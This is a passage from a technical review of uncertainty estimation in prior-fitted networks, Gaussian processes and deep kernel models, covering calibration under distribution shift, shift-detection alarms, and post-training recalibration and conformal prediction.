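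TabPFN's intervals are too wide when the labels contain almost no noise and the data nearly determine the function. On Wing Weight, a function with ten inputs, its error with 400 training points was 0.013, compared with 0.007 for the GP and a noise level of 0.005. Its intervals were 0.082 wide, about six times its error, and had almost no misses.

Neither TabPFN nor the GPs did better overall. The GPs all used one default kernel, and this untuned prior partly explains why they did worse in some comparisons. Johnson and colleagues also tried tuning TabPFN's settings and found no meaningful improvement, so users have less room to fix an unsuitable prior in TabPFN than in a GP.

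### Where the error comes from

Hülskamp and colleagues separate three reasons why a PFN does worse than an oracle that knows the exact process behind each table. Context error arises because a finite number of labelled rows leaves the process uncertain. Amortization error is the gap between the trained network's predictions and the posterior predictive distribution it should output. Prior error arises because real tables differ from the synthetic ones used in pretraining.

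In the earlier sensor example, an oracle that knew a sensor's offset would predict its next reading with only the noise variance, 0.25. The ideal model has seen one reading and has a variance of 0.45, so its context error is $\frac{1}{2}\ln(0.45/0.25)=0.29$ nats of log loss. A network that predicted with a standard deviation 20% below the ideal model's would add 0.06 nats of amortization error. A kind of sensor that never appeared in training would add prior error.

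Context error does not harm calibration, because the ideal model's wider interval already allows for it. Amortization and prior error are what can make the stated uncertainty wrong. In full, the expected excess log loss is

$$P + \lambda\,(A + C + T) + (1-\lambda)\,O.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of real tasks the generator could have produced, and $A$ and $C$ are the amortization and context errors, averaged over the invented tasks. The other three terms make up the prior error. $P$ measures how far real tasks lie from the nearest task the generator can produce. $T$ is positive if real use favours tasks the network handles badly. $O$ is the network's excess loss on tasks outside the generator's range, compared with the nearest task inside it. $O$ can be negative because a network may generalize beyond its training prior.

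Pretraining controls only $A$. Hülskamp and colleagues leave open how to measure the parts of the prior error, which is unfortunate for users because those parts depend on each user's data.

### How close a trained network gets

Measuring $A$ requires the exact posterior predictive distribution, which no one can compute for the generators in current use. Their hidden nodes and discontinuous functions rule out the standard sampling methods, and TabICLv2 discards some of the tables it generates. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore built a simpler prior, in which the label comes from a small neural network with random weights and four inputs. The inputs are either normally distributed or drawn from TabICL's generator. They trained TabICLv2 networks from scratch on this prior. For each test task, they ran 24 long chains of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples plausible weights for the small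 network given the data. Averaging the predictions over these samples gives a reference close to the exact distribution.

The PFNs came very close to the reference with contexts of up to 4,096 rows. With at least 64 rows, they were also well calibrated as classifiers. The slope comparing their confidence with the true probabilities was within 0.03 of 1, where a slope below 1 would mean overconfidence.

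The remaining error came mostly from a few inputs near the boundary between the classes. With 1,024 rows or more, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80% of it. With 4,096 rows, the large network's prediction lay outside the range of all 24 chains on more than a third of inputs. For a network that had seen few large tables in training, the share was two thirds. So a network can be calibrated on average while its probabilities for particular inputs are detectably wrong.

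In regression, the gap between the PFN and the reference at intermediate context sizes came almost entirely from tasks with little noise. The PFN's median was further from the true function than the reference's, and its distribution was correspondingly wider. This matches TabPFN's behaviour on Wing Weight and suggests that the network's approximation, not just an unsuitable prior, makes predictive distributions too wide on nearly noise-free data.

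### Networks that disagree

For real generators, there is no exact posterior predictive distribution to compare a network against, but separately trained networks can be compared with each other. If each network computed that distribution exactly, they would all agree. Hülskamp and colleagues trained small versions of TabICLv2 and of a simplified TabPFN on different synthetic tables and tested them on TabArena, a collection of real datasets.

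With more training tables, the networks' average loss kept approaching its limit at the expected rate. Their disagreement fell quickly up to about 10,000 tables, then slowly. From there to the largest training sets, the share of test rows on which two TabICLv2 networks chose different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Making the networks six times larger lowered this share from 7.5% to 5.9%. Networks can disagree this often and still closely match the reference, because a small change in probability near a class boundary can change the predicted class.

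Averaging the networks' predictions removes part of the error. If $\bar q$ is the average of $K$ predictive distributions $q_k$ and $p$ is the true distribution, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q_k)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\bar q)+\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is zero if the networks agree and positive otherwise. For example, if two networks give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their average log loss is 0.40, and the loss of the averaged probability, 0.7, is 0.36. The identity also shows the limit of this approach. Errors that all the networks share remain in $\bar q$, and no amount of agreement rules them out.

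Ensembles of four or eight networks improved the log predictive density by 1.7% to 3.1% over their average member. Sampling weights near a single trained solution gave a smaller improvement. An ensemble of eight full-size TabICLv2 networks beat its average member on all 51 TabArena datasets. It performed about as well as the official TabICLv2, although each member was trained for only 27.5% as many steps. Together, the eight networks used 2.2 times as many training steps as the official model, and they need eight passes per prediction.

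These gains are in log loss, which measures both accuracy and uncertainty. Hülskamp and colleagues leave the use of disagreement as a warning signal to future work. Little of the gain from averaging came from test rows that the networks predicted confidently, which suggests that disagreement may mostly flag rows on which a single network is already unsure, rather than its confident mistakes. It may therefore add little for abstention.

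### What martingale posteriors add

A PFN's predictive distribution describes the next label. A hospital might want the median length of stay for a certain kind of patient, with an interval that reflects only how well the data determine that median. The PFN gives the median but not this interval, because its distribution mixes noise with lack of knowledge.

An urn example shows how simulating future data can separate the two. Suppose the urn holds one red and one black ball, and we return each ball we draw together with another of the same colour. The next ball is red with probability 50%, but the long-run share of red balls could be anything from 0 to 1. If the urn starts with 500 balls of each colour, the next ball is still red with probability 50%, but the long-run share will almost certainly be between 0.45 and 0.55. We can therefore tell how much we know from the spread of possible long-run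 shares, but not from the probability for the next draw.

A martingale posterior applies this idea to predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) adapts it to PFNs.

1. Start from the PFN's predictive distribution $P_0$ for the row in question.
2. Draw a label $y$ from the current distribution, then move some probability towards it: $P_k=(1-\alpha_k)P_{k-1}+\alpha_k H_k$, where $H_k$ is concentrated around the drawn label.
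3. Repeat this 50 times with shrinking steps $\alpha_k$, and record the median of the drawn labels.
4. Run the whole simulation 50 times. The spread of the 50 medians gives the interval.

The PFN itself could update the distribution after each draw, but Nagler and Rügamer avoid this because it would need a forward pass for every draw. Transformers also tend to violate the martingale property, which requires the current prediction to equal the average of the predictions the model would make after seeing the next label.

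The shortcut limits which rows the method can tell apart. The steps $\alpha_k$ depend on the number of labelled rows and columns, but not on where the new row lies, and every update works on the percentiles of the distribution. Apart from sampling noise, the interval for the median therefore runs between the same two percentiles of $P_0$ for every row of a table. Two rows with the same PFN distribution get the same interval, even if one has noisy labels and the other has hardly any similar examples. For ranking cases within a table, the method adds little information beyond the spread of the original prediction.

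Nagler and Rügamer's method gives intervals of about the right size for medians and other quantiles. On simulated data where the exact posterior is known, coverage of the 90% intervals was roughly correct, though it fell to about 80% in some settings with only 50 rows. On eight real datasets, they computed intervals for the 90th percentile from a fifth of the data and checked whether these contained the prediction of a second PFN that had learned from the other four fifths. With TabPFN, coverage ranged from 79% to 99%. A bootstrap, which reruns the PFN on resampled training rows, had coverage of only 57% to 90% and took longer.

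The second PFN is a convenient substitute for the truth, but it makes the test lenient because it may share the first one's errors. Martingale posteriors also treat the network as fixed, so they can't capture disagreement between separately trained networks, as Hülskamp and colleagues point out.

### Calibration on images, text and sound

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, tested how well a PFN is calibrated on 14 image, text and audio datasets. Calibration could be poor there because the output of an image network, for example, bears little resemblance to the synthetic tables used in pretraining. A pretrained network turned each item into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers or more. The researchers compressed the embeddings, in most settings to fewer than 100 columns, and gave TabPFN v2.5 between 5 and 1,000 labelled examples of each class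 as context.

Across 22,820 runs, TabPFN had the best average rank among nine classifiers on both negative log likelihood and calibration error. In a representative setting, its calibration error was 2.1 to 5.3 times smaller than the average of the other eight, and its accuracy was at least as good as their average. Its calibration advantage was broad, but its accuracy advantage appeared mainly with at least 50 examples per class and at most 32 columns. TabPFN also improved calibration when it replaced the final layer of a network fine-tuned for the task.

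An average over eight methods is an easy standard, since it includes some with notoriously poor probabilities, such as nearest neighbours. Most of the eight also ran without any correction of their probabilities after training. The ranking is better evidence, because it compares TabPFN with each method separately. The result shows that TabPFN's calibration can hold up on data that look very different from its training tables, though not that it will do so on every kind of data. Calibration seems to depend on how the label relates to the columns, and for good embeddings that relation may be simple enough for the generator to have produced many like it. The tests used v2.5, and TabPFN v2.6 and v3 have come out since.

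### When the prior is wrong

Scientific simulators provide tasks with known answers. A simulator generates data from parameters, such as the infection rate in an epidemic model, and the task is to infer a posterior distribution over the parameters from observed data. In *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models*, Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues (2025) ran each simulator many times and gave TabPFN v2 a table with the simulated data as columns and a parameter as the label. The distribution TabPFN predicts for the parameter, given the observed data, is an estimate of the posterior. TabPFN predicts multiple parameters one at a time, each given the previous ones.

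Vetter and colleagues scored each estimated posterior by training a classifier to tell its samples from those of the correct posterior. An accuracy of 0.5 means a perfect match, and 1 a complete mismatch. With only 100 simulations, TabPFN substantially outperformed, on most tasks, two methods that train a new network for every simulator. On a simulator of a nerve cell, it was well calibrated with 1,000 and 100,000 simulations but slightly overconfident with 10,000.

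The next test used deliberately wrong simulations to infer the mean of a two-dimensional normal distribution. The 100 simulations drew this mean from a prior with the wrong centre or spread, or added the wrong noise. The estimates matched the correct posterior less closely as the mismatch grew, and a wrong prior worsened them more than wrong noise did. TabPFN stayed closer to the correct posterior than a specially trained network did over a wider range of mismatches.

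As in the sensor example, a prior with the wrong centre shifts the intervals without widening them, so their width does not reveal the error. Even a perfect PFN would produce these shifted intervals, because the error is in the rows it receives.

In the experiment by Vetter and colleagues, the mismatch was in the table given to TabPFN. Hülskamp and colleagues instead tested a mismatch with the pretraining prior by multiplying the inputs of their test tasks by 1.5, 2 or 3. The labels still came from the same kind of random network, so the correct posterior predictive distribution didn't change and the sampled reference remained valid. For every context of at least 64 rows, the PFN's predictions moved further from the reference as the multiplier increased. With 4,096 rows, the PFN's gap to the reference was larger than the gap between the reference and an oracle that knew the true function,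 so the network's approximation contributed more error than the limited amount of data did.

Tasks with a structure that is rare in ordinary tables may be harder still. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (Pickens, Gohel and Satya, 2026) compared three methods, two of which use TabPFN, on 17 simulator tasks. Taking the best method on each task, the classifier's median accuracy was 0.58 on the ten standard tasks and 0.86 on three tasks with time series, where 0.5 would indicate a match. The method without TabPFN also did badly on the time series, so the pretraining prior can't be the whole explanation.

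Pickens and colleagues found that when TabPFN only summarized the data for another network, the posteriors for single parameters were often good even where the joint posterior was not. Weakness in the joint posterior matters less for a decision about one predicted label than for one that depends on several predictions at once.

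## What happens to the uncertainty when the data change?

Most of the calibration results so far come from tests where the new cases have the same source as the labelled ones. In practice, the source often changes. For example, a hospital might replace its records system, or a company that trained a pricing model on city flats might start selling farmhouses. Abstention then helps only if the model's uncertainty estimates rise where its errors do.

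### Four cases

The house-price example gives four combinations of what can happen to the errors and to the uncertainty.

| What changes | Example | Errors | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, and the features register it | Farmhouses get features unlike any flat's, and the model misprices them | Rise | Rises |
| The inputs, but they map onto familiar features | A farmhouse gets the features of a flat with the same floor area | Rise | Stays the same |
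| The relation between input and label | Identical flats sell for 15% less | Rise | Stays the same |
| The inputs, but the model is still right | Farmhouses look new but follow the same pricing rule | Stay the same | Rises |

When the data change, abstaining on the most uncertain cases removes the new errors only if the change also shows up in the network's features. Under feature collapse, the network gives changed inputs nearly the same features as familiar ones, so these errors stay among the confident predictions. A better network could in principle fix this.

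Better features can't help when the relation between input and label changes. The flat's predicted price is £400,000, with a 90% interval from £340,000 to £460,000. If prices fall by 15%, flats like it sell for £340,000 on average, the bottom of the interval. If errors are normal and the scatter is unchanged, the interval's coverage falls from 90% to 50%. A GP's variance can't reflect the fall, and neither can the uncertainty from a neural process or a PFN until someone adds recent sales to its context.

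When the inputs look new but the model is still right, the extra uncertainty does not reduce accuracy, but it needlessly lowers the answered fraction. If a person takes over the rejected inputs, it also wastes that person's time. A real shift usually mixes several of these cases, so the important quantity is how much of the added error comes with added uncertainty.

### Class probabilities under shift

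The standard early study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), compared seven ways of getting class probabilities from ordinary networks on images, text and online advertisements. It distorted the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Ideally, a model's confidence would have fallen in step with its accuracy, which would have kept its calibration the same.

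Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant chosen on validation data, gave good calibration on undistorted images and much worse calibration on strongly distorted ones. The constant corrects for the network's overconfidence on familiar data, but networks are usually more overconfident on unfamiliar data. Ensembles of ten networks did best on the distorted photographs, and five networks gave most of the gain. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage doesn't come just from their size.

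On handwritten digits, a method that learns a distribution over the network's weights did best under strong shift, though it was the least accurate on ordinary digits. Part of its advantage came from being less confident overall, which helps whenever the other methods are overconfident. But lower confidence overall can't explain why it was also the most accurate on the shifted digits it was confident about.

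Ovadia and colleagues left Gaussian processes out of their comparison because they were hard to train on 37 million advertisements or the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. SNGP's results on corrupted images came a year later.

### Prediction intervals under shift

For regression, the most extensive of these tests is in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, which uses eight image datasets, two of them synthetic. Every method's 90% intervals cover exactly 90% of the validation data. The table shows results for five common methods, including ensembles. Cells is an unshifted version of one of the synthetic datasets.

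| Dataset | Training data | Test data | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 1 to 200 cells per image | The same | About 90% |
| Cells-Tails | 50 to 150 cells | 1 to 200 cells | 59% for an ensemble, 54% for a single network |
| Asset wealth | Satellite images of some African countries | Other African countries | 82–89% |
| Brain tumours | MRI scans | Other scans from the same collection | 82–89% |
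| Heart volume | Hearts at the end of a contraction | Hearts just before a contraction | 60–80% |
| Skin lesions | Austria | Australia | At most about 82% |
| Cell nuclei | Tissue from some institutions | Tissue from others | Mostly 55–70% |
| Buildings | Two American cities | A more rural part of Europe | At most about 81% |

None of the five methods reached 90% coverage on any of the six real datasets. This includes conformal prediction, whose coverage guarantee assumes that old and new data come from the same source. If errors are normally distributed, 59% coverage from 90% intervals means that the errors are about twice as large as the intervals assume. When the benchmark introduced the Cells-Tails shift in steps, coverage fell at each step.

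None of the five is a function-space model, but one of the benchmark's abstention scores is closely related to a deep kernel's variance. It fits a density to the network's features on the training images and rejects a new image if the density at its features is below a threshold, set to reject 5% of validation images.

On Cells-Tails, this raised the single network's coverage from about 54% to 89%, with 54% of the test images answered. Coverage on the rejected images must then have been only about 13%, so rejection removed most of the bad intervals. If the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 200, about half the test images have a count that never occurred in training, and the rejected images were probably roughly these.

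On the heart images, the answered fraction fell to 71%, but coverage rose only from about 73% to 75%. Coverage on the rejected images was about 68%, so their intervals were hardly worse than those for the images the model kept. Many of the rejected images had intervals that contained the true value, and most of the overconfidence remained among the images that resembled the training data. The other real datasets also showed only small improvements. Abstaining based on the network's own predicted variance helped even less, barely changing coverage on the synthetic data.

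The benchmark suggests that real images may need a better density model than a simple fit to the features. The heart images suggest another explanation. The training set included only hearts at the end of a contraction, when their volume is smaller. If an image leaves the volume unclear, the network will lean towards small values, which is right for contracted hearts but wrong for relaxed ones. The relation between image and label has then changed, and a better density model would not detect that change.

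### A deep kernel model after a change of records system

Rios and Abu-Hanna (2022), in *Deep Kernel Learning for Mortality Prediction in the Face of Temporal Shift*, tested a deep kernel model on a data shift that a hospital caused unintentionally when it replaced its records system in 2008. The model predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital, from 17 measurements over the first 48 hours. They trained it on 9,646 stays from before the change and tested it on 7,689 from after. The comparison model was the same recurrent network with an ordinary output layer instead of a Gaussian process.

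They hypothesized that patients unlike those in the training data would get probabilities closer to the overall death rate, which would prevent overconfidence and improve calibration. To check calibration, they fitted a line that predicts the log odds of death from the model's predicted log odds. A calibrated model has intercept 0 and slope 1, and a slope below 1 is again a sign of overconfidence. They also averaged $p(1-p)$ over the predictions. This average is larger when fewer predictions are close to 0 or 1. A second experiment removed the shift by mixing patients from all years.

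| | After the change, deep kernel | After the change, plain network | No shift, deep kernel | No shift, plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for deaths | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| Mean squared error of the probability | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.66 | 1.97 | −0.07 | −0.36 |
| Calibration slope | 0.71 | 0.54 | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| Average $p(1-p)$ | 0.061 | 0.025 | 0.089 | 0.081 |

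After the change, the deep kernel was clearly better calibrated than the plain network and separated deaths from survivals about as well. But it was still badly calibrated. According to the fitted lines, about 19% of the patients it gave a 5% risk died, compared with 59% for the plain network.

Rios and Abu-Hanna attribute the improvement to the GP's response to uncertainty, since its predictions were less extreme than the plain network's. But the hypothesis was about unfamiliar patients, and the results don't support it. About 13% of all patients in the data died. A model that gave everyone this risk would have an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.115. The deep kernel's average was 0.089 without the shift and 0.061 with it, so its predictions were further from the overall death rate after the change. The plain network's predictions moved even further. This comparison is indirect, because the two experiments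 used different training and test patients, but the difference is in the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts.

A simpler explanation is that the deep kernel is more cautious everywhere. Without a shift, its slope was 1.18, which means its predictions weren't extreme enough. (The paper describes this as no significant deviation from 1, but its interval, 1.06 to 1.30, excludes 1.) A model that is slightly underconfident on familiar patients has room before it becomes overconfident on new ones. That caution would have helped calibration in the study even if the model couldn't tell unfamiliar patients from familiar ones.

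The theory doesn't fully support the hypothesis either. Far from its training data, a GP classifier returns to its prior mean. The usual mean of zero corresponds to a probability of 50%, and the classifier returns to the overall death rate only if its mean is fitted to that rate. A direct test would compare how unusual each patient was with how far the prediction moved. Rios and Abu-Hanna left evaluating the model's uncertainty estimates to later work, and the calibration figures come from one selected run of each model.

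### Alarms for prior-fitted networks

In a PFN's synthetic training tables, the labelled rows and the query rows come from the same process, so the PFN never trains on a shift between them. Prior mismatch is a separate problem, in which the user's whole table is unlike the synthetic ones.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested whether an alarm can detect a harmful shift without labels for the new data. They used TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2 on 14 shifts. Seven of the datasets are ordinary tables, such as bank-marketing and heart-disease records, and the other seven are images or text that other networks had turned into columns. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy dropped by more than about 4.8 percentage points, which made seven shifts harmful and seven harmless.

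Each alarm either goes off or doesn't for a whole batch of 128 cases. One of the simplest uses the model's maximum class probability, the probability it gives to the class it predicts. The table compares this alarm with CALD, the monitor that Nguyen and colleagues propose. The last three columns give the share of batches that set off each alarm, with the threshold chosen so that about 5% of unshifted batches do.

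| Dataset | Change in accuracy, points | Maximum probability | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless shifts* | | | | |
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 36% | 92% | 100% |
| Amazon Reviews | −1.5 | 22% | 8% | 13% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 45% | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables Income | −3.1 | 47% | 2% | 58% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
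| CelebA | −4.5 | 37% | 73% | 3% |
| *Harmful shifts* | | | | |
| CivilComments | −7.4 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | −8.9 | 97% | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | −11.6 | 100% | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 to 10.1 | −12.4 | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| UCI Heart | −15.6 | 74% | 71% | 71% |
| PACS | −27.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The maximum probability detected 95% of harmful shifts on average, which suggests that the PFNs' stated confidence usually changes when a shift makes them less accurate. But it also flagged 55% of the harmless batches, including every batch from Adult Income, where the shift made the predictions more accurate.

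### How the CALD monitor works

CALD tests how easily the network can abandon its own predictions on a new batch without getting worse on familiar cases.

1. Set aside some familiar cases with known labels, the anchor set.
2. Record the classes that the PFN predicts for the 128 new cases.
3. Fine-tune the PFN's last layers, the decoder, for 50 steps. One part of the loss rewards correct predictions on the anchor set, and the other rewards disagreement with the recorded predictions on the new cases.
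4. Measure the final loss on the anchor set, then restore the original decoder.
5. Do the same for 50 batches of familiar data. Raise the alarm if the anchor loss for the new batch is lower than about 95% of theirs.

A low anchor loss is the warning sign, which may seem the wrong way round. Write $g_a$ for the gradient of the anchor loss and $g_e$ for the gradient of the disagreement loss. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the anchor loss by about

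$$-\eta\left(\lVert g_a\rVert^2 + \langle g_a, g_e\rangle\right).$$

If the new cases resemble the anchor set, unlearning the predictions on one worsens the predictions on the other, and the inner product of their two gradients is negative. With $\lVert g_a\rVert^2=1$ and an inner product of $-0.6$, the anchor loss falls at only 40% of its normal speed. If the new cases have very different features, the inner product is close to zero, and the anchor loss falls at about its normal speed.

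Nguyen and colleagues prove that the anchor loss is lower on average for shifted batches if the shift is extreme enough. They estimated this condition on ten datasets, and none met it. They therefore measured the interaction between the gradients directly, and it differed in the predicted direction on nine of the ten. The difference was weakest or reversed on CIFAR-10 and UCI Heart, the same two datasets on which the anchor loss hardly distinguished shifted from unshifted batches in that set-up.

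The false-alarm rate has a firmer guarantee. With 50 calibration batches and a 5% threshold, it is at most about 7% if the new batch comes from the same distribution as the familiar ones. The guarantee requires a fixed learning rate, but for the results in the table, Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to help choose the rate for each dataset. A fixed rate gave similar detection on average.

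They conclude that no other method matches CALD's balance between catching harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones. The averages support this for TabICL, where CALD caught 95% of harmful batches and raised an alarm on 43% of harmless ones. For TabPFN, it caught only 77% and raised an alarm on 53%, so it missed more harmful batches than the maximum-probability alarm and was hardly better at ignoring harmless ones. (This comparison is approximate because they report one set of rates for the maximum-probability alarm, not one for each PFN.) They often quote the better of the two versions for each dataset, but a user without labels couldn't tell which version was better. They suspect that TabPFN's decoder, about a tenth the size of TabICL's, is too small to react to shifts that affect only a subgroup.

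### Why an alarm can't match the harm exactly

CALD went off on nearly every batch from Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission, for both PFNs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that some errors of this sort are unavoidable. Let $M$ be the set of inputs on which the model is wrong. If the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, the drop in accuracy is

$$P_{\text{new}}(M)-P_{\text{old}}(M),$$

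the increase in the share of cases that fall in $M$. Nothing that happens outside $M$ matters, but a monitor that compares features reacts to changes everywhere.

Suppose patients fall into four equally common groups, A to D, and the model is wrong about every patient in D and right about everyone else. Its accuracy is 75%. If a fifth of all patients move from A to B, the accuracy stays at 75%, but if they move from A to D, it falls to 55%. The two shifts can look equally large in the features, so the monitor can't distinguish them without information that the mistakes are in D.

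A controlled test with two-dimensional data was consistent with this. Nguyen and colleagues shifted the inputs along the class boundary, which is harmless. CALD stayed near chance for a small shift but raised an alarm for larger ones.

The argument assumes that the monitor has no information about where the model is wrong. A model whose class probabilities stayed calibrated after the shift would provide it, because its average confidence on a batch would equal its accuracy there. In the example, its confidence would be low in group D, and its average confidence would fall from 75% to 55% only when patients moved into D. So detecting harm without labels is no easier than keeping probabilities calibrated under shift.

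Nguyen and colleagues say that CALD cannot detect changes in the relation between input and label. It probably also misses new inputs that map onto familiar features, because their gradients interfere with the anchor set's gradients as much as those of familiar inputs do.

### A verdict on 128 cases

An alarm on a batch doesn't identify which predictions are wrong. On Camelyon17, the drop of 8.9 points amounts to about 11 extra errors in a batch of 128. Discarding the whole batch to avoid those errors also discards the other 117 predictions, most of which are presumably right.

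We also can't infer much about single cases from the high detection rates. Suppose a shift lowers every case's confidence by 0.3 standard deviations. The average over 128 cases then moves by 3.4 standard errors, which is easy to detect. But if we compare one shifted case with one unshifted case, the shifted one has the lower confidence only 58% of the time, so confidence would be nearly useless for deciding which cases to reject. The benchmark is therefore evidence about when to stop using a PFN or collect new labels, but it doesn't measure how well confidence ranks cases by error within a batch, which abstention depends on.

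### Letting the prior depend on the new input

In a GP with a fixed kernel or a Bayesian neural network with the usual prior over weights, the prior is chosen before the new input arrives. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) uses a prior that depends on that input, so that uncertainty can rise where the model is likely to do badly.

They too argue against relying on distance alone, using the example of a logistic regression with one input. If the training data all lie near the boundary between the classes, the model will also predict well at the extremes, despite having no training data there. If the training data lie only at the extremes, the model may do badly near the boundary. A distance-based uncertainty rises in both cases, even though the change in data harms predictions only in the second.

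For two classes, their adaptive prior over the network's weights $\theta$ is

$$p(\theta\mid x_{1:N},x_*)\propto p_*(1-p_*)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to class 1 at training input $x_i$, and $p_*$ is the same for the new input $x_*$. Each factor is largest at a probability of 50%. The prior has the same effect as an imaginary example of each class at every training input and at the new one.

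Suppose two settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, but one gives a probability of 50% for the new input $x_*$ and the other gives 99%. Without the factor for $x_*$, the average prediction is about 75%. The factor is 0.25 for the 50% setting and 0.0099 for the 99% setting, so including it lowers the average to 52%. If the training data favour the 99% setting by 1,000 to 1, the factor only lowers the prediction from 99% to 98%. The prior makes a classifier less certain mainly where the training data don't settle the prediction, as Slavutsky and Blei intend.

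The imaginary examples outnumber the real ones by two to one, so where every real label is class 1, the best-fitting probability of class 1 is only two thirds. The experiments avoid this by multiplying the part of the training objective that contains the prior by a penalty between 0.001 and 0.01. If the penalty applies to the whole divergence from the prior, as its name suggests, this is equivalent to counting every real label 100 to 1,000 times. The new input's effect on the prediction shrinks accordingly, and the uncertainty about the weights becomes much smaller than the stated prior and data justify.

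The formula doesn't have the claimed effect in regression. It uses a normal likelihood with variance 1 and averages over a range of possible labels, so the factor for the new input is a normal curve in the predicted value, centred on the middle of the range. This factor pulls the prediction towards the middle. In a linear model it also reduces the variance of the predicted value, because the product of two normal densities is always narrower than either.

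To train the model for shifts it hasn't seen, Slavutsky and Blei draw small random samples from the training data and treat each as a possible new environment. They prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the new data, provided the new inputs fall in regions where there is some training data. The farmhouses in our example wouldn't meet that condition, and even when it is met, the number of samples needed can be very large. In their tests on photographs of faces, one group makes up 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images. The chance that a random sample of 20 training images contains at least 18 from that group is about 2 in $10^{16}$, and they draw a few hundred samples during training.

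They compared their method with SNGP, DUE and another distance-based method, and report substantially better uncertainty estimates under shift. But on real data they report only accuracy for six image tests and root mean square error for three regression tests. Their method was best or about as good as the best in all nine. This is evidence of better predictions, but it doesn't show that the method's uncertainty matches its errors.

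The only reported calibration errors come from a synthetic classification task with one input. The learned function-space model's error was 0.011, compared with 0.034 for DUE and 0.099 for SNGP. The training data omit the middle of the input range, where the true probability of class 1 passes through 50%. A prior that favours 50% wherever data are missing will do well there whether or not the model detects a shift. A harder test would leave out a region where the true probability is close to 0 or 1.

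## Can the uncertainty be corrected after training?

In many of the faults described so far, the model's uncertainty was too small or too large. The full-batch deep kernel's standard deviations were far too small, and TabPFN's intervals were too wide on nearly noise-free data. A user can measure such a fault on labelled cases held out of training, then correct it without retraining the model.

### Scaling and relabelling

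Variance scaling multiplies every stated standard deviation by one constant $s$. The value that minimizes the negative log likelihood on $n$ held-out cases is

$$s^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

so if the errors are typically twice the stated standard deviation, $s$ is about 2. One constant can repair a lot. In the Boston test by Ober and colleagues, multiplying the deep kernel's standard deviations by 12 would raise its log likelihood from $-67.55$ to about $-0.53$ if they were all equal, not far from the ordinary GP's $-0.33$. The predictions stay the same, and so does their ranking by uncertainty.

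The equivalent for classifiers is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for modern neural networks in 2017. It divides the logits by a constant $T$, also chosen to minimize the negative log likelihood on held-out data. If the logits of two classes differ by 2, then $T=2$ lowers the probability of the likelier class from 88% to 73%. The predicted class never changes, so the accuracy stays the same.

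Quantile recalibration, from *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, can also correct the shape of the distribution. For each stated level $p$, it finds the share of held-out labels that actually fall below the $p$-quantile, and relabels the quantile with that share. In an example that Kuleshov and Deshpande give, half the points lie outside a network's 90% intervals, but its 99% intervals contain nine points out of ten. Recalibration therefore presents the 99% interval as the 90% one. (Iwata and Kumagai trained their deep kernels through a smoothed version of this step.)

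The same relabelling applies to every case, so overconfidence in one group can still cancel underconfidence in another. Kuleshov and Deshpande's method instead learns how the label's distribution depends on the predicted one, so it can widen intervals that were already wide without changing the narrow ones. But two cases with the same predicted distribution still get the same corrected distribution, even if the model is much worse on one of them.

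### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses held-out labels, but it has a coverage guarantee. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the version most relevant here, which divides each error by the model's predicted standard deviation.

1. Set aside $n$ labelled cases, the calibration set, which the model neither trains on nor sees as context.
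2. For each case, compute the score $s_i=|y_i-\mu(x_i)|/\sigma(x_i)$.
3. For coverage $1-\alpha$, let $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest score. If $k$ exceeds $n$, let $\hat q$ be infinite.
4. For a new case, return the interval $\mu(x)\pm\hat q\,\sigma(x)$.

Suppose nine held-out flats have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.0 and 3.1. The model's own 80% intervals, which extend 1.28 standard deviations each way, contain only five of the nine prices. For 80% coverage, $k=8$ and $\hat q=2.0$. A new flat with a predicted price of £400,000 and a standard deviation of £20,000 gets an interval from £360,000 to £440,000. If the standard deviation were £40,000, the interval would run from £320,000 to £480,000.

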